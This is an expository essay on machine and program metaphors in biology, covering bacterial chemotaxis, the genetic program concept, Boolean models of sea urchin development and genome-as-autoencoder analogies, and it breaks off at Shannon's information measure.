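# Machine Metaphors in Biology and the Concept of Agency

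## What it means to call an organism a machine

Biologists often describe living things in engineering terms, such as cellular machinery, genetic programs, switches, feedback and design. Some of these terms have become so ordinary that few people who use them still think of a machine. Others imply a claim about what organisms are, which philosophers and biologists have disputed since the seventeenth century. The dispute also bears on agency, the capacity to act towards goals of one's own. Most people would say that a dog has such goals and a pump does not, but they hesitate over a single cell. Someone who calls the cell a machine has partly accepted, perhaps without noticing, that it has no goals of its own.

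In *Organisms*, the philosopher of biology Nicholson (2013) gave the name "machine conception of the organism" to the strong claim that organisms are machines and that biologists should explain them as such. This claim goes well beyond comparing organisms to machines. In this debate, "machine" usually means a device whose parts work together to produce a set outcome, such as a clock or a pump, though some writers use the word much more widely.

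### A swimming bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* will serve as an example throughout. It is rod-shaped and about two thousandths of a millimetre long, and several thin helical filaments, called flagella, stick out from its surface. At the base of each filament, a ring of proteins sits in the cell's membrane. Protons flowing into the cell past this ring make it turn, which turns the filament. While all the rings turn anticlockwise (seen from behind the cell), the filaments wind together into a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line. Biologists call this a run, and it lasts about a second. When one or more rings turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell lurches round on the spot for about a tenth of a second, which is called a tumble. Then the bundle forms again and the cell sets off in a new, largely random direction.

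Suppose the water on one side holds more aspartate, an amino acid the bacterium can feed on. Aspartate molecules bind to proteins that span the membrane. This changes the proteins' shape and slows a reaction inside the cell that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached sticks to the rings and makes clockwise turning more likely. So when aspartate rises, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often and runs for longer. Slower reactions then return the phosphate reaction to about its earlier rate by adding methyl groups to the membrane proteins, or by removing them when aspartate falls. The length of a run therefore depends mostly on whether the concentration has gone up or down over the last few seconds, and much less on how high it is. Runs that happen to lead into richer water last longer than runs that lead out of it, so over many runs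 and tumbles the cell drifts towards the food, even though any single run may point elsewhere.

Nicholson, in *On being the right size, revisited* (2020), points out that gravity and inertia dominate among large objects, while Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules caused by heat, dominates at the scale of cells. When a bacterium's filaments stop, the water halts it almost at once instead of letting it coast as a boat would. The jostling also keeps turning the cell, so it would lose its heading within about ten seconds even if it never tumbled. Nicholson concludes that our intuitions about familiar machines are a poor guide at this scale, since a machine the size of a molecule could not work the way it does at its ordinary size. This is a good reason to distrust particular comparisons, but it leaves open whether something so small could be a machine of some other kind.

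The account above does not mention a program, a signal, control or a goal. Biologists describing the same process usually call the ring a motor and the aspartate a signal, and say that the methyl groups give the cell a short memory. Critics and defenders of machine metaphors disagree about whether such words add knowledge or are only convenient.

### Physics, mechanisms and machines

A person who calls a bacterium a machine might mean only that it obeys the laws of physics. They might mean that one can explain its swimming by finding the parts and showing how they interact. Or they might mean literally that the bacterium belongs in the same class as clocks and pumps. People easily slide between these claims, but the literal one does not follow from the other two.

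Obeying physics does not make an organism a machine, since rivers and thunderstorms also obey physics and nobody concludes that they are machines. People came to link the two ideas because the alternative to the machine seemed to be vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain some special principle beyond physics and chemistry. Nicholson cites the biochemist Aleksandr Oparin, who wrote that people once saw identifying living things with machines as the only way to save science from the vitalists. But one can reject both vital principles and the machine conception, as Nicholson does.

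A mechanistic explanation must also identify a set of parts whose organised activities bring something about, as the account of aspartate, CheY and the rings does. Geysers have mechanisms too. Water in a narrow channel heats under the weight of the water above it until some of it boils and spills over. This lowers the pressure, and much of the remaining water flashes into steam. The channel then refills and the cycle repeats. Although its parts are identifiable and its cycle is regular, a geyser is not a machine in the sense of a device, because nobody made it and it does nothing for anyone. Nicholson notes that the philosophers who put mechanisms at the centre of biological explanation, including Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and William Bechtel, have kept that project separate from the question of whether organisms are machines.

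What must be added to a mechanism to make it a machine depends on how "machine" is defined. In *Homo ex Machina*, the historian and philosopher of biology Esposito (2025) separates two conceptions. The older, which he calls anthropocentric, defines a machine by the human work it assists or replaces. He finds it in the *Mechanical Problems*, a Greek text from Aristotle's school, which treats a device as the skilled help people need to produce effects that nature does not supply. The modern, non-anthropocentric conception defines a machine by its structure and motion, with little reference to its user. In 1876, the engineer Franz Reuleaux defined a machine as a combination of "resistant bodies" arranged so that natural forces do work with determinate motions. Esposito adds that Reuleaux listed more than twenty definitions by other people, most of which omit the human element entirely.

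A wild bacterium is plainly not a machine on the older conception, because it does no work for anyone. On Reuleaux's conception, the ring and filament at least come close. If "machine" means any system of interacting parts, the bacterium qualifies, but so does the geyser. "Organisms are machines" then adds nothing to "organisms have mechanisms". The claim needs a narrower sense of "machine" to be informative, and it can then be false. Nicholson thinks it is false, chiefly because an organism's activity serves the organism itself, whereas a machine's activity serves its maker or user.

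### From Aristotle's puppets to the computer

People compared organisms to machines long before anyone claimed that organisms are machines. In *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle likened the movement of animals to that of automatic puppets, whose pegs strike one another when someone releases the cables. Esposito observes that Aristotle qualified the comparison in the same passage by noting that animals, unlike puppets, have inner processes such as sensation and imagination. Aristotle also compared the bones and tendons of the forearm to a catapult. He used the puppet to explain how a small change at one point can set a whole body moving, and did not take it as an account of what an animal is.

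The Spanish physician Gómez Pereira claimed in 1554 that animals are complex machines, but the version that shaped biology came from René Descartes in the following century. His *Treatise on Man* ostensibly describes imaginary automata that God has built to resemble human beings, and it explains their workings by comparing them to clocks, fountains and mills. In Nicholson's reconstruction, Descartes reasoned that if a perfectly built automaton would be indistinguishable from a human body, then a full description of the automaton would also explain the body. In a later treatise Descartes wrote about the human body directly, promising to explain "the entire machine of our body".

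A machine's ability to do everything a body does would show that the two are the same kind of thing only if they differ in degree and never in kind. Nicholson points out that Descartes took this for granted. He had reason to, since he held that all matter consists of pieces that move and push one another according to laws, and a machine was the clearest case of that. According to Esposito, Descartes also saw a continuity between people who build machines and a God who builds bodies. A biologist who describes organisms as machines without appealing to a maker needs some other account of what the machine is for.

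Later writers continued to describe organisms as machines, but the kind of machine they had in mind changed. The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie described the body as a self-regulating machine in *L'Homme Machine* (1748), and in 1874 Thomas Huxley defended the Cartesian project as more valid than ever. According to Nicholson, the model in the seventeenth century was a clock, with finely fitted parts that work as a whole, and in the eighteenth a steam engine, which burns fuel, gives off heat and does work. In the nineteenth century it was a chemical factory that coordinates many linked reactions, and in the twentieth a computer that takes in information about its surroundings and returns a suitable response. Descriptions of single organs changed in the same way. The philosopher Georges Canguilhem, whom Nicholson quotes, traced how physiologists saw the nerve first as a passive electrical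 conductor, then as an electrochemical assembly, and later as a circuit with a battery and a condenser.

Fashion alone cannot explain why biologists have compared organisms to the latest machines, because each machine drew attention to something real. Animals take in fuel and give off heat, for example, but comparing them to clocks gave nobody a reason to measure either. The sequence of comparisons is better evidence that a comparison can be productive for a century without being the final word on what organisms are. The productivity of the computer comparison therefore does not settle that question.

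### What a metaphor carries across, and what people use it for

Linguists who study metaphor describe it as a mapping: people use what they know about a familiar subject, the source domain, to organise what they know about a less familiar one, the target domain. The chemist Justus von Liebig, for instance, understood the body as a heat engine and food as its fuel. An engine burns fuel with oxygen, so an animal should use up oxygen in proportion to the food it breaks down, and tests show that it does. A heat engine also gets its work from a difference in temperature between a hot part and a cold part. This relation doesn't carry over, because muscles have no hot and cold ends and draw on chemical energy directly. Physiologists had to test which relations held, since the metaphor itself gave no indication.

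According to Nicholson, machine metaphors are powerful because they let biologists turn established statements about machines into testable hypotheses about organisms. Following the philosopher Michael Bradie, he distinguishes three functions of metaphor in science. A metaphor has a heuristic function when it guides research. For example, calling the protein ring of *E. coli* a motor prompts researchers to ask about its torque, top speed and efficiency, all of which they can measure. A metaphor has a theoretical function when scientists use it to say what something is and to explain it in those terms. It has a rhetorical function when they use it to inform or teach non-specialists.

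According to Nicholson, the phrase "molecular machine" appears mostly in review articles and seldom in research papers. When it does appear in a research paper, it is almost always in the title, abstract or introduction, rather than in the parts that describe and interpret the experiments. He infers that the phrase serves mainly to introduce newcomers to a subfield and to identify who belongs to it.

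Nicholson concludes that the machine conception is valuable as a heuristic, wrong as a theory and harmful as rhetoric. One objection is that biologists have learned so much in three centuries of treating organisms as machines that this success should count as evidence that organisms are machines. Nicholson answers that the success concerns parts. A protein complex does not build or repair itself; it depends on the rest of the cell, somewhat as a machine depends on the people who run it. Treating the complex as a machine therefore works well when it is studied alone, but extending this treatment to the whole cell ignores the fact that the cell does the building and repairing. He adds that the approach works less well on an early embryo, which does not yet have many distinct parts to isolate.

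This answer is fair but limited, and it concedes a lot. Someone who thinks an organism is nothing more than its parts and their interactions will say that a machine-like account of every part, together with an account of how the parts produce one another, is complete. Nicholson will say that organisms stop resembling machines when it comes to this mutual production, and the two can disagree about that even if they agree on every experiment.

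### Do metaphors change how people reason?

Nicholson's worry about rhetoric assumes that a figure of speech can change what people believe. Psychologists have tested this assumption using metaphors for crime rather than organisms. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half the students read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" group. The rest leaned towards social reform. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 3 per cent identified the metaphor as the influence.

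A second version, with online participants, changed a single word in the opening sentence and produced a similar gap, 71 against 54 per cent. But when people had to supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report with neither word in it, the two groups answered almost identically. Asked which aspect of the city's problem they would investigate further, 40 per cent of the "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, against 22 per cent of the "virus" readers. That difference also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky take this to mean that an early metaphor gives readers a frame for interpreting what comes next. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies and did not have to think of their own.

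Other groups have had trouble finding this effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that added a neutral version calling crime a "problem", and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), its average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that also asked for people's preferences beforehand, participants shifted towards enforcement after reading about crime, whatever the wording.

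Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied to Steen and colleagues in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* by recoding one answer option, neighbourhood watch schemes. People had earlier rated these schemes as a form of enforcement (59 on a scale of 100), but by 2014 rated them closer to reform (37). With the option recoded, Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that the framing effect appears in Steen and colleagues' large data set too. Recoding someone else's null result after the fact is weak evidence, even with ratings to support it. Their new experiments are stronger evidence, especially one in which they again report the effect after leaving out the disputed option and offering only police patrols or school reform. A German replication by Christmann and Göhring (2016), *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, does little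 to settle the question. With 115 participants, they found a difference at p = 0.034 on a one-tailed test, but only after setting aside the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was not significant. They had also planned their sample for a medium-sized effect (w = 0.3), whereas the earlier multiple-choice experiments had found effects of 0.15 to 0.17.

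The effect is probably real, but it is small and easily lost. None of these experiments tested whether it extends to trained researchers reasoning about their own subject. The participants were students and online workers who spent a few minutes reading about an invented city. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the topic, and may have less effect on people who already hold an opinion, which would make specialists hard to sway. Two of the original findings suggest that biologists could still be influenced. The metaphor worked when it came first, and students are taught that the cell is a factory long before they see the data. It also affected what people chose to investigate, and that choice is a large part of research. Both arguments extrapolate from a five-minute questionnaire to a career, so they are reasons to suspect an effect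 on biologists rather than to conclude that there is one.

Evidence about biologists themselves has to come from the history of their work, where it is harder to separate the metaphor's effect from other influences. In the commentary *Metaphors, machines and the meaning of life*, Nerlich (2019) argues that the picture of the cell as a mechanism and microscope images of fixed compartments reinforced each other, so most biologists were slow to see the cell as fluid. However, she attributes their eventual change of view to new imaging and experimental methods, and the machine metaphors remained in use afterward.

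## Program: the idea that genes instruct the organism

A cat's fertilised egg grows into a cat and a dog's into a dog, although neither egg looks like the animal it becomes. Since 1961 many biologists have explained this by saying that the egg's DNA contains a program. The word has guided research as well as teaching. Nicholson (2014), in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, gives the example of Sydney Brenner, who made the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* a standard laboratory animal and hoped to connect its genes to its behaviour by working out the logic of its genetic program.

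A gene, as the term is used here, is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA, which it then usually uses as a template for a protein. When a cell does this, biologists say it expresses the gene. Nearly all the cells in an animal's body have the same genes, but a nerve cell and a skin cell express different ones. Much of the difference comes from proteins called transcription factors, which bind to DNA near a gene and make the cell more or less likely to copy it.

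### From code-script to program

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger suggested in *What Is Life?* (1944) that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for an organism's whole future development. He wrote that a mind that knew every causal connection could read the script and tell whether an egg would become a black cock or a speckled hen. In a passage that Nicholson quotes, he added that chromosomes also carry out the script, making them "architect's plan and builder's craft" in one, but he did not explain how a plan could build anything.

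The mathematician John von Neumann separated the plan from the builder. In a 1948 lecture, he described an imaginary machine that reproduces itself. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller, which sets the other two to work in turn. If the machine is given a description of these three parts, the constructor builds a new set, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. Because the machine both follows the description and copies it, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. Cells similarly use DNA as a template for proteins and duplicate it before they divide. But von Neumann's description cannot build anything without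 a parent machine to read it.

Two papers brought the word "program" into biology in 1961. In June, François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a review of how *E. coli* controls its protein production. The bacterium makes the enzymes that digest the sugar lactose only when lactose is present. Otherwise, a repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the copying of the genes for those enzymes. Jacob and Monod ended by speculating briefly that, besides separate blueprints for the cell's components, the genome holds "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used the word for different reasons in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, published in November.

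Peluffo (2015), in *The "Genetic Program"*, points out that neither paper cites the other or contains the exact phrase "genetic program". He compares Mayr's and Monod's ideas, draws on unpublished letters, and suggests that the term had a common source and was already in informal use. Jacob and Monod may not have been thinking of computers. Peluffo reports Michel Morange's suggestion that they may have meant a schedule of events, like a conference programme. By 1970 Jacob plainly did mean computers, since he compared the genetic material of an egg to a computer's magnetic tape. Yet he told a television interviewer in 1979 that nobody knew what language the program was written in.

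### Why Mayr wanted a program

An embryo seems to develop toward adulthood, and a migrating bird seems to fly toward its winter feeding ground. Such behavior is hard to explain by physical causes, because causes come before their effects and a goal lies in the future. Vitalists had explained it by special life forces, but Mayr (1961) objected that they were replacing one unknown with another.

Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes, in his terms, were the shortening days, which had already made the bird ready to leave, and a cold air mass that arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that the warbler's ancestors had evolved a genetic constitution that makes warblers respond to such cues. The warbler carries a program in its DNA, shaped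 by past natural selection, which produces behaviour that suits the future without the bird or anyone else foreseeing it. According to Mayr, a programmed individual can therefore act purposefully, but a historical process such as evolution cannot. Jacob later joked that biologists had treated explanation by purposes like a woman they could not live without but did not want to be seen with in public, and that the concept of a program gave the relationship legal status.

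This solution works only if the program can be identified independently of the behaviour it explains. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, follow the historian and philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller in separating the "developmental program", the orderly steps observable in an embryo, from the "genetic program", which is supposed to cause them. Inferring the genetic program from the orderliness alone explains nothing. Nicholson makes the same point with the Earth, which orbits the Sun reliably although nobody supposes that it follows a program.

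### Does DNA fit the definition?

A computer program, in the ordinary sense, consists of stored instructions that an interpreter carries out in a definite order. DNA certainly stores something, since a fixed code relates the sequence of a gene to the sequence of building blocks in a protein. Mitchell and Cheney are willing to call a gene a kind of blueprint for its protein. But the parts of DNA that affect when and where a cell makes the protein are binding sites, whose sequence determines how tightly various molecules stick to them. One can read a binding site as an instruction ("copy this gene if protein B is present") only by describing the site and the protein together.

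The cell also contains an interpreter: the proteins and other molecules that copy DNA and build proteins from the copies. But a computer's hardware exists before the program runs, whereas in an embryo the program is supposed to produce the organism that runs it. Nicholson concludes that the idea is logically incoherent, because the program needs its own output to run. Jacob had noticed this circularity himself, and in a passage that Rheinberger (2023) quotes, he wrote that only the products of the genetic message can interpret it.

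A program can build the hardware that runs it without contradiction, so "incoherent" is too strong. Von Neumann's machine builds the hardware that will run its description, which is possible because the parent machine comes first. Likewise, an egg starts life with proteins that its mother's cells made, and Mitchell and Cheney add that the mother's own genome directed their production. Nicholson's partial answer is that some structures do not trace back to genes in the same way. A cell's membranes, for example, grow only from existing membranes, which serve as templates. He can also point out that von Neumann's offspring does nothing until the parent has finished it, whereas an embryo has to keep working while it builds itself. A self-building program therefore lacks the clean division between software and hardware that made the comparison with a computer attractive.

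DNA is least like a program in its order, because an embryo does not work along a strand of DNA from beginning to end. The developmental biologist Eric Davidson, one of the metaphor's strongest defenders, described the regulatory part of the genome as an "unordered, linear array" of modules. Nicholson also argues that a program gives the same result because it follows the same steps every time, while embryos reach the same result through molecular events that differ in number, order and kind. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher John Dupré. A friend you ask to buy a loaf of bread will probably bring you one, but probably won't if you instead give them a list of exact movements, starting with twelve paces north-west.

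This argument counts against a rigid list of steps, but many programs don't work that way. In a spreadsheet, each formula recalculates whenever its inputs change, so there is no fixed order of execution from the user's point of view. If the genome is a program, it is much more like a spreadsheet than a recipe, and a defender of the program metaphor can accept everything in Dupré's example.

In 1990 Henri Atlan and Moshe Koppel proposed that DNA is closer to data than to a program. In their view, the program is spread through the rest of the cell, which retrieves information from the DNA as it runs. Keller noticed that Jacob's magnetic tape metaphor also fits this view, since a tape can hold either data or instructions. The physiologist Denis Noble also prefers to call DNA a database. In *Biophysics and systems biology*, he argues that if we keep the word "program," it must include steps that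 involve the rest of the organism, because much of the logic lies outside the DNA.

Inspecting DNA cannot settle whether it is a program or data. The same computer file is a program when a processor runs it and data when another program copies it. The answer depends on where the conditional logic, the "if" and the "and", is located. *E. coli* fully expresses its lactose genes when lactose is present and glucose is absent. This rule requires two binding sites in the DNA and two proteins in the cell that respond to the sugars.

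### Nicholson's three charges

Nicholson argues that the program metaphor has spread three mistaken beliefs about development. One, which he calls "genetic animism", is the belief that genes start, direct and control development. DNA is among the least reactive molecules in the cell and does nothing until other molecules act on it. Nicholson quotes the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who complained that people call genes "self-replicating" although nobody calls a manuscript in a photocopier self-replicating. In 1995, the researchers who discovered the role of the fruit fly gene *eyeless* called it a "master control gene" for making eyes, because expressing it set off the long series of reactions that forms an eye. Richard Burian later remarked that "switch gene" would have described the same finding. Further work showed that a group of genes is needed to start an eye.

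The charge of "neo-preformationism" refers to an old theory that a tiny, complete animal lies folded up in the egg or sperm and only has to grow. Nicholson thinks biologists have kept the theory but replaced the tiny animal with information. He cites a 1988 justification for the Human Genome Project in which the scientist Charles DeLisi said the chromosomes of the fertilised egg contain a complete set of instructions for development. Nicholson objects that the same genes give different results in different surroundings. In some reptiles, the temperature of the eggs determines the sex of the young.

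This criticism applies only partly to Mayr and Jacob. Mayr wrote in 1961 that genetic programs are often "open" and may specify only a range of possible responses. A young cowbird, which grows up in another species' nest, seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. A newly hatched goose will accept as its parent the first moving object it can follow. Mayr took this to mean that the cowbird's program includes the appearance of its own species, while the goose's includes only a readiness to learn what its parent looks like. When the television interviewer suggested that our entire life is written in our genes, Jacob said of course not. He said that asking how much of a person's intellectual performance is nature and how much is nurture was like asking the same about Romeo's love for Juliet. Still, both men treated any flexibility in an organism as something the program allows.

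Susan Oyama's *The Ontogeny of Information* treats the genome as one of several resources that an organism inherits, along with the egg cell and its environment, and denies that the genome controls the others. Keller (2015), in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, describes today's picture of the genome as an "exquisitely sensitive reactive system" that regulates protein production in response to signals from the cell, which partly reflect conditions outside it. On this view, the cell has at least as much influence over the genome as the genome has over it.

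The lactose genes fit Keller's description well, since the sugars outside the cell determine whether it uses those genes. But it doesn't follow that everything an embryo needs has the same role. Differences in DNA explain much of the difference between a cat embryo and a dog embryo, whereas the oxygen they both need doesn't. Mitchell and Cheney find Oyama's notion of a resource "decidedly vague", and it does seem to discard a real asymmetry between genes and other resources as well as an exaggerated one.

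Nicholson's remaining charge concerns "developmental computability", the belief that with complete knowledge of the egg one could calculate the embryo. In 1994 the embryologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether this could be done given the egg's full DNA sequence and the location of all its proteins and RNA. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg answered that it must be possible, because the system that builds an embryo is a machine and whatever a machine executes is computable. Nicholson replies that Rosenberg has assumed the point in dispute.

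### A sea urchin embryo in equations

Wolpert's question has had a partial test. Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned decades of experiments on a sea urchin into a computer model of its early gene expression. They modelled the network of about fifty genes that goes to work in the cells that will form the gut, the skeleton and some other tissues. In the model, each gene is either on (1) or off (0), and each has an equation that gives its state from the states of other genes. Davidson (2013), in *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, gives an example of the form, which one can write like this, with time *t* in hours:

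A(*t*) = 1 if B(*t* − 3) = 1 and C(*t* − 3) = 1 and D(*t* − 2) = 0; otherwise A(*t*) = 0.

The model is Boolean, meaning that its only values are 1 (on) and 0 (off). In one equation, gene A is on if B and C were both on three hours ago and D was off two hours ago. Other equations cover signals between cells, so a gene in one cell can depend on whether a neighbouring cell is producing a signal. The model divides this part of the embryo into four regions. Every hour, up to thirty hours after fertilisation, it runs all the equations on the current state of each region to produce the next state.

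Davidson reports that between 18 and 30 hours, the model was correct in 130 of 132 cases, where each case is one gene in one region. *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a detailed review on the Node, a website for developmental biologists, describes the two failures. In the model, the gene *wnt8* stayed on too long, and another gene came on in a region where it is silent in the real embryo. The reviewer attributes the failures to network inputs that nobody has found yet.

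The equations came from experiments on the same network, so this agreement tests whether the connections the team had already found are enough to produce the patterns they had already seen, not whether the model can predict unknown ones. The connections are nearly enough, which is still surprising. The model also reproduced the effect of a change to the network. When the team removed the signal gene *delta* from the future skeleton cells, two genes switched off in the neighbouring region and several gut genes switched on, as happens in real embryos. The model also indicated effects on genes that nobody had yet checked. In 1935, Sven Hörstadius moved a few cells from the bottom of a sea urchin embryo to the top, and the embryo grew a second gut there. Peter and colleagues imitated this by giving the model's top cells the starting factors of the bottom ones. Three rings of cells then appeared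 around them, with the gene activity of the tissues that Hörstadius's transplant had produced.

Peter and colleagues conclude that one can explain this complex process "solely in terms of genomic regulatory code". But they also had to supply the embryo's shape, including the changing pattern of neighbouring cells, and the materials the mother leaves in the egg. The three-hour delay in the equations came from an earlier calculation of how quickly sea urchin cells make RNA and protein at 15 degrees. Davidson reports that a delay of four hours "totally ruins" the result. This sensitivity is reassuring, because a model that fits any numbers would be worthless, but it also means that the equations work only with a delay that depends on temperature and chemistry.

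The model computes which genes are on, not the embryo's shape. It ends at about the time the gut begins to fold inwards. Davidson thought a complete model was only a matter of time, effort and resources, according to a California Institute of Technology press release, *A model for development* (2012). *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* has since applied the same approach to sea squirts. It describes a Boolean rule for the gene *Nodal*, which is off in normal 16-cell embryos. The rule predicted that a signalling protein in the sea water would turn the gene on in one half of the embryo, and it did.

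Calculating a process, as forecasters do with the weather, does not show that the process is itself a calculation. Nicholson is therefore right that a successful Boolean model cannot prove that genes execute a program. However, he also calls computability an illusion, which is hard to accept without qualification because a large part of early sea urchin development turned out to be computable from the regulatory network and a modest amount of other information.

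### Chance in single cells

Nicholson's main argument against computability is that gene expression is partly random. This was hard to see for a long time because biologists measured large numbers of cells together. If you give a flask of *E. coli* a small dose of a chemical that mimics lactose, the amount of lactose-digesting enzyme in the flask rises gradually. But Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner showed in 1957 that each cell made either very little enzyme or about as much as it could, and that the average rose because more and more cells had switched over. A switched cell also makes a pump protein that brings in more of the chemical, so a cell that starts to respond soon responds fully.

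Some cells switched before others, even though they were genetically alike and shared a flask. Michael Elowitz and colleagues measured the role of chance in such differences in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell* (2002). They gave *E. coli* two genes for fluorescent proteins of different colours, with identical control sequences in front of both. Cells differ in general ways, for example in how many copying enzymes they contain, but such differences should affect both genes alike. If nothing else mattered, a cell with a lot of one colour would have a lot of the other. But in many cells the colours did not match, so two genes with the same controls had produced different amounts of protein in the same cell at the same time. In 2008, Paul Choi and colleagues traced the lactose switch to a chance event. Now and then the repressor falls off the DNA completely, and before it can bind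 again the cell makes a burst of pumps, which may be enough to make it switch.

These experiments rule out the kind of prediction Schrödinger imagined, at least for single cells. Even someone who knew everything about the DNA and the surroundings could not predict when a particular repressor will fall off. The experiments also count indirectly against a simple picture of genes as switches. The lactose genes are close to all-or-nothing, but Mitchell and Cheney point out that this is unusual, because cells turn most genes up and down by degrees. Jacob and Monod had therefore studied an atypical case when they proposed that their findings in bacteria might explain how embryos develop.

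Davidson's reply concerns embryos, where unreliable molecules produce sharp and repeatable patterns. He argues that a sea urchin gene turns on long before the proteins that activate it reach their final level, so the exact level matters little. Feedback within cells and signals between them reduce the variation further. In his simulations, which used sea urchin values, the amounts in a single cell varied by less than 30 per cent. If he is right, a model of this embryo can omit the noise and still reproduce the pattern.

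The evidence on both sides is therefore compatible. A deterministic program is a poor description of what happens in one cell but a fair approximation for some embryos. Programs can also involve randomness, and many draw random numbers. But the noise does not always average out in embryos. Mitchell and Cheney note that genetically identical animals turn out differently even when raised in almost identical conditions.

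### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney want to replace the program with another idea from computing, and compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a type of artificial neural network. The network's encoder compresses each picture it receives, say of a horse, into a few numbers in a narrow layer. Its decoder reconstructs the picture from those numbers, and training adjusts the network until the reconstructions resemble the originals. Because so few numbers can't record every detail, they (the "latent variables") come to represent general features of horses, and usually no single number stands for a leg or an ear. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives ranges of probable values instead of exact ones. The decoder can then use values drawn from these ranges to produce pictures of horses that were never in the training set, which makes the network a generative model.

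In the comparison, the genome corresponds to the latent variables, development to the decoder, and evolution to the encoder. The genome is far too small to list the position and type of every cell in a body. Mitchell and Cheney say it instead limits what the chemistry and physics of cells would do anyway, so that an embryo tends towards certain outcomes. They connect this with a 1957 drawing by the biologist Conrad Waddington, in which a ball representing a cell rolls down a landscape of branching valleys. Ropes running from many pegs underneath pull the landscape into shape. Each peg is a gene, so every valley depends on many genes and every gene affects many valleys.

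This picture fits geneticists' findings better than a list of instructions does. Thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, influence a typical trait, and most variants influence several traits. Yet breeders can change one trait without changing all the others. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the same is true of some networks that generate faces. No single latent variable controls age or facial hair, but certain combinations do, and one can alter age without changing the rest of the face.

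A separate experiment from 2024 gives some support to the idea of a compact genome. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues used a small artificial network as a "genome" that specifies the connections of a much larger one. The larger network could perform well without any training of its own. This result shows that a short code can specify a complicated circuit without listing its connections, though it does not show that real genomes do so.

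Mitchell and Cheney do not claim that the genome is an autoencoder, and they warn against the habit of describing life in terms of the latest technology. They point out that an embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops and keep rebuilding it as new cell types appear. They also note that randomness comes from the decoding in an embryo, but from the latent variables in a variational autoencoder. It seems more serious that nothing in biology turns a particular body into a genome, as an encoder turns a particular picture into a code. Evolution is much more like the training of a network than like an encoder, and Mitchell and Cheney themselves describe it as learning. So the comparison with a decoder works better than the comparison with a whole autoencoder.

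They argue that their proposal, unlike "blueprint" or "recipe", can be expressed mathematically and may even be the basis of a theory. So far, it mostly explains facts that geneticists already knew, and the sea urchin equations have made more exact predictions. The proposal would be much stronger if it predicted something that Waddington's pegs and ropes do not.

### Who is acting?

Mayr introduced the program so that biologists could say that a bird acts purposefully. But if the bird does so because of its program, the purpose may not be the bird's own. When a robot welds car bodies, most people would say that the goal is the manufacturer's. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins likewise described organisms as "robot vehicles blindly programmed" to preserve their genes. On this view, the genes are the actors and the organism serves them. Mayr instead counted the programmed individual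 as the one that acts, though he counted a programmed computer as such an individual too.

Dawkins's argument about evolution concerns which genes become more common over many generations, and it can be stated without calling anything a program or a vehicle. If DNA is a database instead of a program, as Atlan, Koppel and Noble suggest, then the cell is the actor and uses its genes when it needs them. This change of metaphor reverses the roles of cell and genes without requiring any different experimental results.

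When a swimming *E. coli* meets more aspartate, it responds within seconds by putting off its next tumble, using proteins it already has. Making a new protein takes a minute or more, so no gene can direct the response while it is happening. Calling the genes the actor therefore credits them with a response they take no part in at the time. The genes do help explain why the cell has those proteins, and selection among past bacteria helps explain why it has those genes.

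## Information: what cells process and whether they compute

When *E. coli* delays tumbling because the aspartate concentration is rising, biologists often say that the cell is processing information about food. They may mean only that events inside the cell vary with events outside it. Or they may mean that something inside the cell is about food in the way a sentence can be, and so could be mistaken. Researchers have measured the correlations in bits, but no measurement has settled whether anything in a cell is about something in this second sense.

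### Shannon's measure

The mathematician Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948, while working for the Bell telephone company's laboratories. It starts from uncertainty. If a signal S takes various values s with probabilities p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has an entropy of 2. Someone who observes a response R that depends on the signal usually has less uncertainty afterwards. The average reduction is the mutual information,

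I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R),

where H(S|R) is the average uncertainty about the signal that remains once R is known.

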